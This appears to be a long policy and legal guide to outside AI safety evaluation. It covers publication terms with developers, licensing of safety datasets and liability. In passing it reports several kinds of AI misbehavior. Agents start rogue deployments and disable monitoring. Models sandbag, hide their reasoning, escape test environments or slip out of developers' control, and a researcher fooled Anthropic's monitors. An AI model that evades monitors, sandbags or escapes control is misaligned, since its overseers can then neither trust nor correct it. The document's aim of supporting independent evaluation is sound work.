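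An evaluator that does not need prior approval to publish may still choose to withhold some details. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. As UK AISI summarizes the proposal, evaluators would still withhold details such as working jailbreaks or datasets on biological weapons.

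Companies offer different terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, surveyed them and examined their public documents. It reports that Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction, and that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, lets them publish without approval once the model is released. Under Google DeepMind's arrangement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits none of the four terms, outside groups chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data. Google's staff then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Google did not name the groups.

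### Tests before and after release

According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators who independently test a model OpenAI has deployed can publish without its approval. Tests before release take place under an NDA, so publications based on them need OpenAI's prior approval. OpenAI also has the final say over what it includes about outside tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It shows evaluators its summary of their findings so they can check the facts.

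Evaluators could therefore repeat the most important tests on the public model after launch. The NDA will not cover the new results, although the terms of service still apply. METR says it could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

But some tests need access the public never gets, such as METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's excerpts also exclude results from versions it has not released. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. An evaluator who saw only the public model's answers would have had much weaker evidence for this. Prior approval therefore matters most for findings about hidden behavior, which are also the hardest for the public to check.

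An evaluator can publish more than a paragraph in the developer's own document. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, has released reports on pre-release assessments independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, in a post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve. When a reader asked about redactions, Lucas Sato of METR said the organization had removed details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that "none of the redactions had any effect on our conclusions or tone".

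Sato also argued that such a review is reasonable for a public document that METR never intended as formal oversight. This is a fair defense as long as readers know about the arrangement, and METR included a note about its independence in the report. But readers have to trust METR on whether the redactions mattered.

The checklist shows what information can be lost through redaction. METR can't test everything it needs to know about a model, so it asks the developer to confirm certain facts, such as whether training gave the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists five assumptions in a table and summarizes what OpenAI said about each (METR, 2025). Most of the entries are informative. For example, OpenAI said it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work.

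The last entry in the table concerns METR's forecast of how far OpenAI's models could improve over the next six months. METR estimated that the models would probably still fail more than half the time at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, which helped it conclude that the risk was low. The table records only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions" behind the estimate. METR disclosed this and said it had not verified any of OpenAI's statements, but a reader who wanted to check the forecast would not know what OpenAI had told METR.

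### The first Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated different terms for its first Frontier Risk Report, the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to models and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. After METR wrote the private reports, the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, published on May 19.

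The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. In the table's terms above, the companies had prior approval over their own facts but only notice of METR's conclusions.

Until a company approved its first non-public fact for publication, it could also leave the project for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had left. This presumably made it easier for cautious companies to join, but it means the public can't know whether a company with worse results took part and withdrew.

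METR disclosed other limits. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. METR objected to redactions only when it felt strongly, avoided drawing attention to comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

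The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, METR's outside counsel on the agreements. It came out about nine weeks after the assessment window ended, but METR was also writing during that time, so the companies' approvals can't account for all nine weeks.

### Whether the terms bought access at the cost of independence

METR has often said that better access improved its work. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, said greater access and improved methods had made its evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful, as quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying that depth of access let METR put limits on the risk in the Frontier Risk Report without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR wrote the *Progress Report* partly for its donors, so it had some reason to present the project favorably. But the claim is plausible,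 because outsiders can't study companies' internal AI agents through a public API.

METR got deeper access under looser publication terms, so developers were not simply trading access for control over publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's whole post on GPT-5, but it gave up that right for the Frontier Risk Report, which involved more non-public information. The companies instead kept control of which facts METR could use. This may be better for an evaluator because it can write its conclusions freely, but it still needs facts to support them.

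That control began with METR's questions. Planned Obsolescence reports that each question had to have an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, and that lawyers and communications staff looked at the answers before METR received them. METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Some of this caution may be unavoidable when four competing companies share secrets with the same evaluator, but it makes it harder for the evaluator to find anything unexpected.

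The published findings suggest that METR kept its independence on the main points. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also disclosed that its researcher inside Anthropic had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, though it added that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. A company with full control over the text might well have tried to soften both findings.

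METR says it published less supporting detail, and fewer unflattering claims and comparisons between companies, because of the terms and the relationships behind them. The loss seems modest for a pilot that found limited risk. It would matter more if the risk were high, because a company would then have a much stronger reason to redact its information or withdraw silently.

METR now has a page of principles, "Our approach to working with AI companies", which covers projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the results, but some assessors decline it. METR's policy of refusing company money removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the companies' permission for its next project, which is the pressure it described in the Frontier Risk Report.

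### A clause with a deadline

An evaluator that can't get notice-only terms should aim for confidentiality review with a deadline. The wording below is invented, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

> The evaluator will send its draft report to two named people at the developer at least 10 business days before publication. Within those 10 days, the developer may ask the evaluator in writing to remove specific passages that contain confidential information, and must give a reason for each. The developer may point out errors but may not require changes to the evaluator's conclusions. If the developer does not reply in time, it consents to publication. The evaluator may tell readers where it removed material and whether this affected its conclusions.

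Ten business days is realistic, because Anthropic spent no more than 11 calendar days on the final versions of METR's review and the companies in the Frontier Risk Report had a week. The developer's lawyers will worry that a missed email could release a trade secret. Sending the draft to two people helps, and the evaluator could also agree to send a reminder on the eighth day.

The clause fails if it relies on a definition of confidential information as broad as OpenAI's. For example, an evaluator might run 50 tests on an unreleased model and find that it disables its monitoring software in seven of them. The draft gives this number, quotes two transcripts and concludes that the developer should not rely on the monitor. On the ninth day, the developer asks the evaluator to remove the number and both quotations because they come from a non-public model. The developer has met the deadline,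 given a reason and left the conclusion alone, but readers no longer have any evidence for that conclusion. The developer could also argue that the conclusion is confidential, since the evaluator reached it by using the model. A confidentiality review on these terms gives the developer something close to prior approval.

A narrower definition of confidential information would fix most of this. For the purpose of the report, it could cover only model weights, details of architecture and training, personal data, and specific documents the developer has marked secret for a stated reason. The definition should expressly exclude the evaluator's test scores, its descriptions of the model's behavior and its conclusions. If the developer wants scores kept secret until launch, the evaluator can agree to withhold them until release or 90 days after testing, whichever comes first, so that the findings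 don't stay secret indefinitely if the model is shelved. The contract should also name a neutral person to settle disputes within five business days, because a lawyer facing a deadline may object to everything to be safe.

Before signing, the evaluator can write a one-page mock report with invented results and ask the developer's lawyers to mark what they would remove. If they cross out most of the page, the two sides can still change the agreement's definition of confidential information.

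## License and data-provenance checks on outside research

Before a developer uses code or data from an outside researcher, its lawyers have to establish that the company may use it. For data, they check the provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, who made it and what its licenses allow. A safety project often includes a paper, a code repository, a dataset and perhaps a trained model. Each part can have a different owner, and the license file in the repository may cover only the code.

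### Reading, testing, training and shipping

The same license can permit one use and bar another, so the lawyers ask what staff plan to do with the material. Anyone may read a published paper and write new code for the method it describes, because copyright protects wording and code but not ideas, though a patent on the method could still restrict this. If the company only runs an outside test internally, it can delete the files afterwards. Training a model on outside data is harder to undo, because nobody can reliably remove one dataset's influence from a finished model. Shipping the material in a product triggers any license conditions on distribution.

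The table gives the answers a cautious lawyer would probably start from. The exact terms can change any of them.

| Material | Internal evaluation | Training a model | Shipping in a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code under a permissive license | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the required notices |
| Code under a copyleft license | Yes | Usually yes | Only if the company accepts a duty to share source code |
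| Data for non-commercial use | Doubtful | Usually no | No |
| Data with no license | Doubtful | Only with permission or a legal exception | Only with permission or a legal exception |
| Outputs of a rival's model | Usually yes | Usually no | Depends on the rival's terms |

If a researcher asks a company to "use" a dataset without saying how, the company's lawyers may assess the riskiest possible use. They have fewer risks to consider if the request is only for internal evaluation.

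### Software licenses, patents and universities

Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change and sell the code if they keep the copyright notice and the license text. Under a copyleft license such as the GPL, anyone who distributes a program containing the code must offer the program's source code on the same terms. A developer that runs a GPL tool only on its own machines isn't distributing it, so it doesn't have to share the source code. The Affero GPL extends the duty to modified programs that people use over a network, which is how most people use a chatbot. Some companies therefore ban Affero code, and a single Affero dependency can delay a project whose own code is under MIT.

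Apache 2.0 also includes a patent license. Each contributor licenses any of their patents that their own contribution would infringe, and a user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses that license. The MIT license doesn't mention patents, so if a university has patented a detection method and a doctoral student posts the code under MIT, the developer's lawyers can't be sure that the license covers the patent.

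The student may not have had the right to license the code. Many universities claim ownership of inventions, and sometimes software, that their staff make or that outside funders pay for. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act lets universities keep ownership of inventions made with federal money. A careful lawyer will ask for a letter from the university's technology-transfer office.

OpenAI's *Service terms* state that output from its coding tools may be subject to other people's licenses, including open-source ones. A team should therefore scan its code for copied material even if AI agents wrote it.

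### Data licenses and personal data

Non-commercial licenses cause trouble for frontier developers because these developers are businesses. Creative Commons, whose licenses are common on datasets, defines non-commercial use as use not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. Training a paid chatbot clearly falls outside that definition. A safety team's check of whether the chatbot lies could be classified either way, since it serves the public but also helps the company sell the product.

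Lawyers disagree about how to treat a dataset that has no license. Copyright applies by default, so the cautious view is that no license means no permission. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, argue that such a dataset comes with no conditions and "can often be treated as commercially viable", depending on the country and how much risk the developer will accept. A company that authors have already sued is unlikely to accept much risk.

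Personal data needs a separate check. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people rights over information about them regardless of who owns the copyright, so the creator of a dataset can't sign those rights away. If a dataset contains transcripts from real users, the lawyers will ask what the researchers told those users and what happens if a user asks to have a conversation deleted after a model has trained on it.

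### How often the labels are wrong

A lawyer can't rely on the license label on a hosting site. Mahari and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning, and compared the licenses chosen by the datasets' creators with the labels on three sites. The labels were missing for 69% of the datasets on Hugging Face, 70% on Papers with Code and 72% on GitHub. The auditors cut the share without a license to about 30% by searching papers and repositories by hand.

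The audit's summary also reports error rates above 50%, but that figure counts missing labels as errors. More important for a developer, the full results show that of 432 datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face labeled 122 (28%) as open to commercial use, GitHub 58 (13%) and Papers with Code only 7 (2%). One common cause was that uploaders assumed the license on a project's code also covered its data.

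These figures are three years old, and later audits cover far more material in less depth. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project adopted a model, it dropped restrictive terms by relicensing under a permissive license. An outside team's repository can therefore be labeled as MIT-licensed while depending on a model whose license forbids what the developer wants to do.

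Even correctly labeled items often lack the license documents that should come with them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) looked at permissively labeled items from 15 verified organizations with large followings on Hugging Face. Only Intel (20% of its items), Ai2 (5.1%) and Microsoft (1.7%) included any license text. The license file should also name the copyright holder, and without that name a lawyer can't tell who gave permission. Few owners are likely to sue over the missing file itself.

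*Don't Trust the Label*, a July 2026 audit, could study only the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training data. It also relied on labels that uploaders supplied, so it could detect when a restriction disappeared between one project and the next, but not when a label was wrong from the start. To find those errors, someone still has to read the original paper and license, as Mahari and colleagues did.

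### Outputs of a rival's model

Researchers often use commercial chatbots to write or label training data. About 12% of the datasets in the 2023 audit had annotations made with OpenAI's models. The main restriction on using such data comes from contract rather than copyright. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 gives customers ownership of their outputs but forbids them to use those outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on a chatbot's outputs might not infringe copyright.

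A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Mahari and colleagues note that a third party who merely downloads the outputs may not be bound by OpenAI's terms, though OpenAI could try other claims, such as unfair competition. This may be little help to a frontier developer, which may have its own OpenAI account and so have accepted the same terms.

The terms also differ between companies and over time. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets customers train classifiers (models that sort data into categories) as long as they don't distribute or sell them to third parties. The equivalent clause in the March 2023 terms (OpenAI, 2023) has no such exception. OpenAI's *Education terms* also ban competing models, so using a university account doesn't avoid the restriction. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* forbid customers to train competing models, and its *Usage Policy* requires prior authorization to train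 any AI model on Claude's outputs. A research team should therefore record the date, model and account type for every output it generates.

Developers take these terms seriously, at least when they are the ones harmed by a breach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. A safety dataset of 25,000 transcripts is 640 times smaller and has a different purpose, but a developer's lawyers would still not want a rival to find it in the training data, especially if the developer had made such accusations itself.

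### What two court cases added

Two US cases have given lawyers figures and facts to cite when they refuse a dataset. In the first, authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books bought legally, but not on pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed.

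The official notice to authors put the damages a court could award at $200 to $150,000 per work. If an outside dataset contained 100 pirated books, Anthropic would owe $300,000 at the settlement's rate, or $15 million at the top of the court's range. The settlement wouldn't protect Anthropic from these claims, because authors kept their claims about anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025.

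In the second case, the copying began outside the company that trained the model. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Its contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 training memos. LegalEase and a subcontractor framed the questions in the memos using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. ROSS's product showed users only passages from public court opinions.

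ROSS still lost its appeal. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided in September, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the Third Circuit that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed copying. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. A developer that adopts a finished dataset is in a different position from one that commissioned it, but its lawyers will want to know how the outside team wrote every prompt.

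Commentators disagree about the ruling. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. ROSS competed directly with Thomson Reuters and its system generated no text, so the decision doesn't settle whether a safety team may copy a dataset to test a chatbot.

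Copying safety datasets may still be harder to defend as fair use than copying books. The court stressed that ROSS used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". Mahari and colleagues had argued in 2023 that fair use is less likely to cover datasets made specifically for training, because whoever copies one uses it as its creator intended. A company that trains a deception detector on someone else's deception-detection data is using the data in this way.

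### An invented example: the deception detector

Suppose a university team offers a developer a deception detector, a small model that reads a conversation and estimates whether the AI in it is lying. The team trained the detector on 40,000 transcripts. A model from one of the developer's competitors produced 25,000 of them, 10,000 come from a dataset with a non-commercial license, and the other 5,000, which the team made itself, have no restrictions. On a cautious reading, the developer can train on only those 5,000, or 12.5% of the total.

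The detector is also a problem because it was trained on all 40,000. Mahari and colleagues say it remains unclear whether a trained model counts as a derivative work of its training data. If it does, the data's owners would have a claim over the model. A cautious developer would want the team to retrain the detector on the 5,000, which might make it work less well.

What the team may do also depends on which rival's model produced the transcripts. If they came from OpenAI under the May 2025 agreement, the team could train a detector for its own use, because a detector is a classifier and the agreement makes an exception for classifiers. Giving the detector to another company would probably count as distribution, and the exception would no longer apply. If the transcripts came from Claude under Anthropic's current policy, the team needed authorization before it trained anything.

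The developer and the team have three ways forward.

| Option | Transcripts usable for training | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the rival's 25,000 with the developer's own model | 30,000 (75%) | New transcripts may need new labels |
| Get permission for the 10,000 non-commercial ones | 15,000 (37.5%) | The creator may not own everything in them |
| Use the restricted data only for evaluation | 5,000 (12.5%) | The company can test the detector but not improve it much |

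The team can recover the most by regenerating the data, which means sending its prompts to the developer's model and saving the new answers. This works only if the rival's model didn't write the prompts too. If the experiment told the model when to lie, the team already has the labels. If people must spend two minutes reading each transcript, labeling takes about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. The new detector would learn how the developer's model lies, which is useful to the developer but makes the detector less general.

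If one research group owns the 10,000 transcripts, getting permission could take a single email. The permission has to cover the developer, because a license for only the university team doesn't help. Asking the rival about its 25,000 is also worthwhile, though it has little reason to help a competitor train anything. If the group agrees and the team regenerates the rival's data, all 40,000 places are filled.

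Evaluation can start soonest. The developer could retrain the detector on the clean 5,000 and test it on the rival's 25,000 to see whether it works on an unfamiliar model. It is less clear whether the developer could test on the non-commercial 10,000, because the license restricts the purpose of any use, including testing. Engineers would have to keep the test files out of the training data and shouldn't repeatedly tune the detector against the test results, because that starts to look like development. The best plan is probably to begin this evaluation while the team regenerates the data and waits for an answer about permission.

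### Whether these checks hold up safety research

The evidence that license checks slow safety work is indirect. Mahari and colleagues write that missing licenses force risk-averse developers to avoid many valuable datasets. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that ByteDance's founder barred the company's researchers from training on rivals' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. Both suggest that such restrictions change what companies build, but neither describes a safety project delayed by a license check. The audits count labels rather than days of legal review, so the length of any delay to safety research can only be inferred.

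### What to do before offering the work

Researchers can do much of the lawyers' work in advance. They should put a license file in the repository, name the copyright holder in it, and state which license covers each of the code, the data and the model weights. Apache 2.0 is a good default for code because it includes a patent license. If a university may own the work, the team should get its written consent before approaching a company, so that the review doesn't have to wait for it.

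Each dataset needs a record of its source. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates such records for popular datasets, but a few lines of text are enough. An invented entry might read:

> Set B contains 10,000 transcripts, downloaded on March 3, 2026. Its creators state in their paper that the license is non-commercial. The set contains no real users' messages. We used it to train versions 1 and 2 of the detector.

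Software dependencies are easier to check because scanners can list them along with their licenses. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that can resolve 86.4% of the license conflicts in software applications. But a scanner won't detect that a transcript came from a rival's chatbot if nobody recorded its source.

Everyone who contributed should also confirm in writing that they made their part and agree to its license. Large open-source projects use contributor agreements for this, while smaller ones often ask each person to add a signed statement when submitting code. Teams should collect these before anyone leaves, because one former member who doesn't reply can delay the whole package.

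Finally, the team can keep restricted data in separate folders and train a second version of the detector on only the unrestricted data. If that version works nearly as well, the developer can adopt it without waiting for permission.

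## Liability and legal exposure on both sides

An outside team can face legal claims over the testing itself, even if its code and data are properly licensed. The developer also faces legal risk, mostly because of what the tests might find. Each side's lawyers will try to shift these risks onto the other side, and the liability clauses set out how the risks are finally divided.

### What researchers risk

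For a researcher who tests a released model from an ordinary account, the most likely penalty is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. It gave no warning or reason when it suspended an artist who had found that its image generator plagiarized existing work. A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars in fees and may struggle to open a new account, because companies can block credit cards and email addresses.

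The company could also sue for breach of contract, though it would have to prove that the breach caused it a loss. Two US statutes are more worrying. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorization or exceeds the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted material. Violating either statute can also lead to criminal charges.

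It is unclear how well either statute fits a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. That helps a researcher with a valid account, but probably not one who opens a new account after a ban. Companies do argue that research on their models can amount to hacking. OpenAI said this of the New York Times's research into its model after the newspaper sued it over copyright.

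An evaluator testing an unreleased model under contract faces less risk under these statutes because the developer has authorized the access. Its largest legal risk is a leak. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a developer can claim its losses, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the misuse was willful and malicious. A contract claim is easier to bring because the developer only has to show that the evaluator broke its promise and caused a loss, not that the information was a trade secret.

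### Legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They proposed that AI companies make two commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, in which the company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for testing and for disclosing flaws. In the proposed wording, the company gives up DMCA claims, treats the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any conflicting terms of service. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make known that the research was done in good faith.

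A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. Under one, the company would review research proposals promptly and openly, avoid penalizing good-faith research, and offer an appeal when it restricts an account. It could also let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a research account. Researchers need this protection as well as a promise not to sue, because a company could keep that promise and still lock them out.

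The safe harbors in place in early 2024 mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, and left out jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could have withdrawn its protection after an embarrassing finding. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

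It is harder to tell how much research these policies prevented. The evidence comes from informal discussions among Longpre's co-authors and their colleagues, who had all chosen to do safety research. People who gave up for fear of a lawsuit were not in the sample, so the evidence may understate the problem.

OpenAI is the clearest case of a company adopting part of the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) said a year later that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same review of seven companies. HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research in January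 2026. It applies only to companies that adopt it, so researchers still have to check each developer's policy.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that the department planned to encourage similar testing of AI. A prosecutors' policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, declined to exempt AI safety research from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. If that is right, researchers have more to gain from a technical safe harbor than from a change to the DMCA.

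Longpre and colleagues wrote about released models, so an evaluator invited to test an unreleased one should put the same promises in its access agreement. The agreement should name the people and the kinds of attack it authorizes, and say that the developer won't suspend them for those attacks. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, clear authorization may also help distinguish a test from a data breach under many privacy laws. That could matter if an evaluator came across customers' conversations.

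### A written finding as evidence

The developer's lawyers will read an evaluator's report as something a court may see. Plaintiffs often have a stronger case, and a better chance of punitive damages, if they can prove that a company knew about a danger. An outside report is good evidence of that knowledge because it has a date, experts wrote it, and the company received it.

Plaintiffs are already looking for this kind of proof. When Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, the state's attorney general said they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to Fortune (2026). Florida wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. In a private suit, the plaintiff's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous and cite a warning from the company's own safety researchers (*Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026).

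In November, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit accusing OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

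The allegations against OpenAI are unproven, and the company may yet defeat them. But a lawyer deciding whether an evaluator may write "the monitor missed seven sabotage attempts" will picture that sentence quoted in the next complaint, and possibly in several. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had filed separately but shared lawyers, and that their complaints contained long identical passages. If one state obtained a damaging report, the other seven would probably ask for it too.

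Government investigators can also demand documents before they sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on the same day. It wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency can use these documents to compare what a company knew with what it told customers, so an evaluator's draft that contradicts a launch announcement would be very relevant. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

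An NDA gives little protection against a subpoena, because two private parties can't agree to ignore one. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A developer's emails to an outside evaluator also fall into that last category.

Investigators also use technical reports quickly. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states about the July 2026 hacking of Hugging Face. The letter took its count of more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent from Hugging Face's interim technical report.

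### What privilege can protect

A developer's lawyers may suggest that the evaluator work for them instead of for the research team, so that its findings stay privileged. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and it can extend to an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. A related US rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A court can still order the party to hand over the factual parts of these documents if the other side has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere.

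Neither rule protects the underlying facts. If an agent escaped its test environment, a plaintiff can demand the logs and question the engineers under oath. Sending the logs to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged, but the lawyer's advice about what the escape means for the company usually stays protected.

Courts also ask why somebody wrote a report. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm hire the security company Mandiant to investigate. Capital One already had a standing contract with Mandiant for incident response, and the new agreement covered much the same work on the same terms. The bank shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one for business reasons anyway.

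If a developer promises in advance to let an evaluator investigate serious AI incidents, a court can more easily treat an investigation as ordinary business. That may benefit the public, but the developer's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to sign such an agreement.

After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another for its lawyers. In 2015, a federal court in Minnesota upheld most of its privilege claims over the lawyers' work. A frontier developer could similarly let an outside evaluator investigate for publication while its lawyers commission their own confidential analysis. This costs more, and engineers have to answer many questions twice, but the evaluator can keep its right to publish.

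A single privileged investigation makes publication much harder. Publishing a privileged report gives up the privilege, and a court may extend the loss to unpublished documents on the same subject. Giving the report to a regulator has a similar effect in most US courts. The lawyers therefore have a strong reason to forbid publication, and they also decide what the evaluator examines and who reads the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A privileged report that nobody outside the company can read would be an example. An evaluator offered this arrangement should ask to write a separate report that it can publish, or accept that it is doing private consulting.

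### Refusing tests is risky too

A developer can't escape liability simply by staying ignorant. In negligence cases, courts consider what a reasonable company would have known and done. In another suit against OpenAI, the *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) attributes user Allan Brooks's mental health crisis to an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Lines's lawyers similarly allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week. If a court accepts this reasoning, plaintiffs won't need a damaging test report, because they can point to tests the company didn't run.

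A developer also cannot rely on its competitors' failure to test. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that would have warned of a storm, even though few tug owners supplied them. As outside testing becomes common among frontier developers, refusing it will become even harder to defend.

Outside tests can also help a developer defend its claims. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards in question weren't required because the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI based this claim on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment, and it has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. A thorough outside test might have supported OpenAI's position, or shown before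 the release that it was wrong.

The greatest legal danger for a developer is probably learning of a serious problem and doing nothing. A company that receives a bad finding, investigates it and delays a release can show a court that it acted responsibly. If it ships the model unchanged and someone gets hurt, the same finding will be very damaging. Its lawyers therefore have a good reason to ask for time to respond to findings, but much less reason to refuse tests. The developer could use the 10-day confidentiality review to write a response, which the evaluator would publish with its report.

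Some findings require immediate action. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had misused government systems, a federal task force announced in October 2026 that AI companies must immediately notify and remediate when incidents occur, according to Curi. The agreement should let the developer do both without the evaluator's permission.

### What an evaluator could owe

Evaluators can also be wrong. If an evaluator reports that a model is unlikely to sabotage its users' work, and the model deletes a hospital's records a month after release, the developer could claim that the evaluator was careless and broke its contract. To limit this risk, the contract should require reasonable professional care and say that the evaluator doesn't guarantee it will find every danger.

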